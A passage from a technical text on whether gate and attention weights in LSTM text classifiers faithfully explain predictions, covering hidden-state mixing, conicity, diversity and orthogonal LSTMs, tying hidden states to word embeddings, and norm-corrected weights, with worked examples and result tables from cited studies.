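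But these tokens can still matter. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what their hidden states compute rather than how much attention they receive. Their evidence is preliminary because they based each Llama result on two random seeds and confirmed the increase in attention only at short range.

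### What carries over to gate-weighted pooling

Gate-weighted pooling applies weights to hidden states that the LSTM has already computed, so a researcher can freeze those states and shuffle, replace or zero the weights, as with attention. The researcher can also use Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline. To test only the gate weights in Chen and colleagues' encoder, the researcher should keep the mean-pooled and max-pooled vectors fixed.

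The results would need more careful interpretation because gate weights are probably much flatter than attention weights. In the earlier ten-word example, they were about 0.109 for each content word and 0.091 for each stop word. Swapping the content words' weights with the stop words' weights would change any entry of the pooled vector by at most 0.19, and then only if that entry were 1 at every content word and -1 at every stop word. A random shuffle would usually change it far less. The prediction would hardly move even if the gates ranked the words perfectly, so a small effect would show that the weights make little difference, but not that the ranking is wrong.

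An unrestricted search for alternative weights would be unfair for a similar reason. It could put all the weight on one word, which gate sizes can't do unless nearly every other gate closes. A fairer search would allow only weights within the range the trained gates produce.

Training a network to rely on a word while giving it a low pooling weight should also be possible, but somewhat harder than with attention. Closing the input gates at "she" lowers its pooling weight and also stops the LSTM from writing that word's candidate to memory. However, the forget and output gates at "she" still depend on the word, so they could pass on some information about it. This would be easier in Chen and colleagues' encoder, because its two lower layers could copy the information to neighbouring words before the top layer's gates act on it.

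### Why gates inside the recurrence need different tests

Changing an attention weight in these LSTM classifiers doesn't affect any hidden state, but changing a gate inside an LSTM alters the cell state at that step and usually the hidden state, which influences every later gate and candidate.

In the three-token example, the final memory was 0.048. Setting the first token's input gate to zero and holding everything else fixed gives -0.260. If the altered hidden states also changed the third token's candidate from -0.6 to 0.6, the final memory would be 0.341. Holding everything else fixed measures only the token's direct contribution, and it uses later gate values that the network would not have computed. Letting the network run on includes the indirect effects, but then the change in the prediction can't be attributed to one gate.

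Bastings and Filippova report an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that even attention can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can change it without also changing other variables. This is a practical problem for gates, but it is mostly a matter of definition for attention over finished hidden states, since Jain and Wallace's software did hold those states fixed.

The effect of changing a gate can also depend on the word's position. In a 20-word sentence, a change at the first word can affect 19 later steps, while a change at the last word affects none. Shuffling all the input gates would therefore not separate a word's importance from the number of steps after it. A fairer test would change one gate at a time and compare words in similar positions.

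Transformers have a version of this problem, because changing attention in one layer alters the layers above it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces the attention weights of selected heads with uniform ones and lets the rest of the model run normally. This measures how much a whole head contributes to the model's performance. An equivalent LSTM experiment would fix one memory entry's input gate at its average value for a whole sentence. That could show whether the network's performance depends on this gate varying, but not which word it varies for.

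Some of the other tests don't require changing the gates. A researcher could train several LSTMs with different seeds and compare how they rank words by gate size, or use the gate sizes as weights in Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple model. A researcher could also adapt AT2 by using removal experiments to learn a coefficient for each entry of the gate vector, instead of averaging the entries. The score could then leave out entries unrelated to the prediction, but it would still be the same for "wonderful" and "dreadful" if both opened the same gates by the same amount.

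## Whether a weight on a hidden state is a weight on a token

Gate-weighted pooling and attention both multiply the hidden state at each position by a weight, which a heat map then shows as a colour on the word at that position. But an LSTM's hidden state also contains information from earlier words, and in a bidirectional LSTM from later words too. Both methods therefore share a weakness, since a large weight at one word's position can pass on information from a different word.

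Suppose a left-to-right LSTM with one memory entry reads the review "a dreadful film". Its forget and output gates are all 1, and its pooling weights are proportional to its input gates.

| | a | dreadful | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate and pooling weight | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Candidate | 0 | -0.9 | 0 |
| Memory | 0 | -0.27 | -0.27 |
| Hidden state | 0 | -0.264 | -0.264 |
| Weight times hidden state | 0 | -0.079 | -0.158 |

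The last position, "film", has the largest weight and supplies two thirds of the pooled value of -0.237, although the LSTM wrote nothing to memory there. The whole value comes from "dreadful", whose own position has a weight of only 0.3. A right-to-left LSTM that behaved in the same way would also carry "dreadful" into its hidden state at "a". A bidirectional network would then have information from "dreadful" at all three positions, so almost any set of weights would give the right label.

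### How widely hidden states mix words

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured this mixing in bidirectional LSTMs with attention. For each hidden state, they computed how strongly its length responds to a small change in each word's embedding, and converted these responses to shares of the total. They then calculated the entropy of the shares, scaled from 0, when one word has all the influence, to 1, when all words have equal influence. The average entropy was 0.71 for whole film reviews, 0.75 for newsgroup posts and 0.93 for film review sentences.

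For a sentence of 17 words, an entropy of 0.93 could mean that about 14 of the words have equal influence on a hidden state and the rest have none. It could also mean that the hidden state's own word has 25% of the influence and the other 16 share the rest equally, in which case the state still depends on its own word five times as much as on any other. The entropy therefore shows that mixing is extensive, but not whether a state's own word still stands out. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that tokens mix heavily in transformers, yet most hidden states can still be identified as belonging to a particular token.

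A second measurement by Meister and colleagues is more useful to a reader of heat maps. They ranked positions by attention weight and used Kendall correlations to compare this ranking with two rankings by gradient, one for the hidden states and one for the words.

| | Film reviews (IMDB) | Newsgroup posts | Film review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, hidden states | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
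| Ordinary attention, words | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Sparse attention, hidden states | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Sparse attention, words | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Part of the agreement with hidden states follows from the model's structure. If the classifier is linear, the direct derivative of the score with respect to a hidden state is the attention weight times a vector that is the same at every position, so its size is proportional to the weight. The drop in agreement from about 0.8 for hidden states to about 0.3 for words is more informative, because it shows how much of the ranking is lost between the two.

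Sparse attention replaces the softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero, which makes heat maps look much sharper. It brought the agreement with hidden states close to 1, but clearly improved the agreement with words only for film review sentences. Sharpening gate weights, which tend to be flat, would probably have the same limitation, because each weight would still apply to a hidden state that mixes information from several tokens.

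Meister and colleagues also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training. Accuracy on whole film reviews fell from 90% to 76% when only the attention could change, but stayed at 90% when the rest of the network could change too. They infer that in the second case the network moved information to the positions that now had the attention weight.

### Conicity and interchangeable weights

Hidden states that all contain much the same information may also be similar vectors. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured their similarity with *conicity*, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

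$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar{h}), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

A conicity near 1 means that the hidden states point in nearly the same direction. In ordinary LSTMs trained on text classification, SNLI, paraphrase detection and question answering, average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. Vectors with random directions would have given 0.02 to 0.30, depending on the dataset.

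The random values differ mainly because of text length. If $T$ vectors of equal length are at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{T}$ with their mean, which is 0.24 for 17 words and 0.02 for 1,700. Conicity also overstates how similar vectors are. For vectors of equal length, its square is the average cosine over all pairs, so a conicity of 0.77 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.59, and 0.43 to only 0.18. The states are clearly more similar than chance, but at the low end of the range they still point in quite different directions.

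To see why similarity matters, write each hidden state as a shared part $m$ plus a remainder $d_t$. Because the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = m + \sum_t \alpha_t d_t$$

The part that the hidden states share reaches the classifier unchanged, so the weights affect only how the remaining parts are combined. For example, with hidden states of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.9, -0.2), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (0.9, 0.16), and swapping the weights gives (0.9, -0.16). A classifier that uses only the first dimension makes the same prediction both times, but one that uses only the sign of the second dimension reverses its prediction, even though the cosine between the two states is 0.91. High conicity therefore makes it likely that changing the weights won't change the prediction, but this depends on which differences between the states the classifier uses.

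Conicity also doesn't measure mixing directly. Suppose every hidden state contained only the previous word. The states would be as varied as the words, so conicity would be low and the weights would matter. But each weight would appear one word too late on the heat map.

### LSTMs with more varied hidden states

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of lowering conicity. Their *orthogonal LSTM* computes a hidden state $\hat{h}_t$ in the usual way and then subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the sum $s_t$ of all earlier hidden states:

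$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot s_t}{s_t \cdot s_t}\, s_t$$

If the earlier states add up to (1, 0) and the LSTM computes (0.9, 0.4), the new hidden state is (0, 0.4). The next step's gates use this altered state, so they change too. The *diversity LSTM* keeps the standard equations and adds a multiple of the conicity to the training loss. This reduced conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24, compared with 0.07 to 0.33 for the orthogonal version.

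The table compares accuracy, in percent, with that of a network that processes each word without context. The last two columns give the Pearson correlation between attention weights and the gradients for the words.

| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
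| Film reviews (IMDB) | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrases of questions | 78.7 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| SNLI | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Attention agrees better with gradients in the diversity LSTM than in the ordinary LSTM on every task except SNLI. The ordinary LSTM's correlations are much higher than those Jain and Wallace reported, partly because Mohankumar and colleagues chose a statistic that is less sensitive to the ranking of words with tiny weights.

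The diversity LSTM is hardly more accurate than the network without context on the two film review tasks, so its weights may be easier to interpret partly because it uses less context. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the CNN questions the diversity LSTM keeps four fifths of the ordinary LSTM's 26-point lead over the network without context.

Mohankumar and colleagues repeated Serrano and Smith's removal test. On several tasks, the ordinary LSTM again kept its prediction until a large share of the hidden states had been removed, while both modified versions changed theirs much sooner. Shuffling the weights also changed the modified networks' outputs far more than the ordinary LSTM's. These tests show that the modified networks' predictions depend on the weights, but they change hidden states or their weights rather than words, so they don't show which words the states carry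 information about.

In a further test that does concern words, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second network to select a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict accurately, then added up the attention on those words. For whole film reviews, the selected words received 47% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 76% of the diversity LSTM's, even though the diversity LSTM's selection was shorter (17% of the text, compared with 22%). For Amazon reviews, the share rose only from 35% to 40%, and the diversity LSTM's selection was longer.

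The diversity LSTM also gave less attention to punctuation than the ordinary LSTM. In Yelp reviews, punctuation marks make up 11% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 3.1% of the diversity LSTM's. The ordinary LSTM's heat map may describe its hidden states accurately even though it looks wrong, since the state at a full stop can summarise the sentence before it.

Judging such maps by eye can be misleading. On SNLI, the task in most studies of gate size, annotators preferred the diversity LSTM's heat maps for 62% of pairs, even though those maps agreed slightly less with the gradients.

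### Tying hidden states to their own words

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, address the link between position and word more directly. They point out that training on labels alone gives an LSTM no reason to keep a word's information in the hidden state at that word. Using bidirectional LSTMs, they compared several ways of keeping it there. One simply joins the word's embedding to the hidden state. Another, *tying*, adds a penalty for the distance between the two:

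$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert_2^2$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A third method hides 15% of the tokens during training and has the network predict them from context, as BERT does.

The table shows F1 scores in percent, averaged over five runs, and how many points each network loses when its attention weights are shuffled.

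| Task | Ordinary F1 | Loss | Tied F1 | Loss | Masked-word F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| World or business news | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| Baseball or hockey newsgroup | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

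Tying lowers F1 by about a point on most tasks and makes the networks much more sensitive to their attention weights. Joining the embedding to the hidden state doesn't increase this sensitivity on whole film reviews, where the loss is 14.0 points, about the same as for the ordinary network. This may be because the classifier can ignore the added embedding and keep using the hidden state, which mixes in other tokens.

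Tutek and Šnajder also measured the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, which is higher the more reliably a word can be identified from its hidden state. For common words in whole film reviews, it was 2.5 in the ordinary network, 5.2 with tying, and 5.0 when they added the embedding to the hidden state, although the other results of adding resembled those of joining the two. A word can therefore be easy to identify from its hidden state even when that state contains enough information about other words to make the weights interchangeable.

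Their clearest evidence of mixing comes from splitting the prediction by position. With a linear classifier, the score before the final sigmoid is

$$W\sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t (W h_t + b)$$

The term in brackets on the right is the score the network would give if all the attention were on position $t$. Most words in a news article should give a probability near 0.5, because they reveal little about whether it concerns world events or business. In the ordinary network, a single position gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.89, so most hidden states already encoded the predicted label. Tying lowered this average to 0.62. For whole film reviews, it lowered the average from 0.63 to 0.53.

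Greater sensitivity to the weights is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. With tying, most hidden states are close to the decision boundary, so a small bias can determine every label when the weight is spread over them. On whole film reviews, equal weights cut the tied network's F1 from 87.1 to 30.9, which is worse than random guessing on balanced classes. This suggests that the network was giving most reviews the same label. Tutek and Šnajder say their methods are not enough to make attention trustworthy, and call for data in which people have marked the relevant words. Such data would test plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

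Depth also matters, and Chen and colleagues' gated encoder has three LSTM layers. In Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary experiments on whole film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered an ordinary network's score by 13.4 points with one layer but only 1.4 with three. More layers may mix the words more thoroughly, or the deeper network may have learned nearly equal weights, which shuffling would hardly change.

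Tying could also make gate size less informative. If the hidden state has to resemble the current word at every position, it needs new content each time, so the input gates might have to open as much for "the" as for "nap". The weights would then correspond more clearly to single words but differ less from word to word.

### Correcting a weight for the size of its vector

A weight's effect also depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. In BERT, as described earlier, separator tokens get large attention weights but contribute little because their vectors are short. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the norm of its transformed vector. They also tested this on a German-to-English translation transformer by matching each English word with the German word that had the highest score. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8% with weights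 alone and 25.0% with the norms included, compared with 28.4% for a standard word-alignment program.

How to correct for gate size depends on what the gate multiplies. For gate-weighted pooling, the corrected value is the pooling weight times the norm of the hidden state. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, and their hidden states have norms of 4, 1 and 3. The products are 1.20, 0.45 and 0.75, so the second token drops from first place to last. For a gate inside the recurrence, the corrected value is the norm of $i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, the input gate times the candidate.

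These two corrections can give the most weight to different words. In "a dreadful film", correcting the pooling weights gives "film" a share of 0.67 and "dreadful" 0.33, a worse result for "film" than in the original heat map. The hidden state at "film" has the same length as the one at "dreadful" because it has the same content. Multiplying each input gate by its candidate gives "dreadful" the entire share.

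Tracing the pooled vector back to words requires including the memory between them. The earlier formula for a plain average of cell states does this if the pooling weight at each position replaces $1/T$. "Dreadful" then adds (0.3 + 0.6) × 0.3 × (-0.9) = -0.243, and the other two words add zero. The actual pooled value is -0.237, and the tanh accounts for the difference. Like a token's contribution, this calculation covers only the direct path through memory.

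### Direction, interactions and the later classifier

Even if every hidden state represented only its own word, an attention weight would still have no sign, and multiplying it by a norm wouldn't add one. Tutek and Šnajder's scores by position do have a sign, and multiplying them by the weights gives a more useful map. For example, if "dull but charming" has attention weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and scores of -2, 0 and 3, the products are -1.0, 0 and 1.2. The prediction is positive because of "charming", although a heat map of the weights is strongest at "dull".

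Removing the mixture altogether would also remove context the network needs to handle negation. A linear classifier can handle both "not good" and "not bad" only if "not" changes the hidden state or the weight at the next word. A large weight at "good" then applies to "good" as modified by "not", which the heat map cannot show.

The split by position also requires a linear classifier. Chen and colleagues' classifier is nonlinear and compares the two sentence vectors, so the effect of a hidden state in the hypothesis depends on the premise. In Mohankumar and colleagues' SNLI network, attention covers only one of the two sentences and the other supplies the query, so even perfect attention weights would leave out the words in the query sentence that helped decide the label.

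Another option is to trace the mixture back to the tokens without changing the network, as relevance propagation does for LSTMs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods for transformers. One of them, ALTI-Logit, computes how much each token contributes to each hidden state within a layer, then multiplies these contributions through the layers back to the input. The paper cites earlier studies that found attention-based maps inferior to methods of this kind. However, some of these methods treat the attention weights as constants, so they can miss a token whose only effect was to change those weights.
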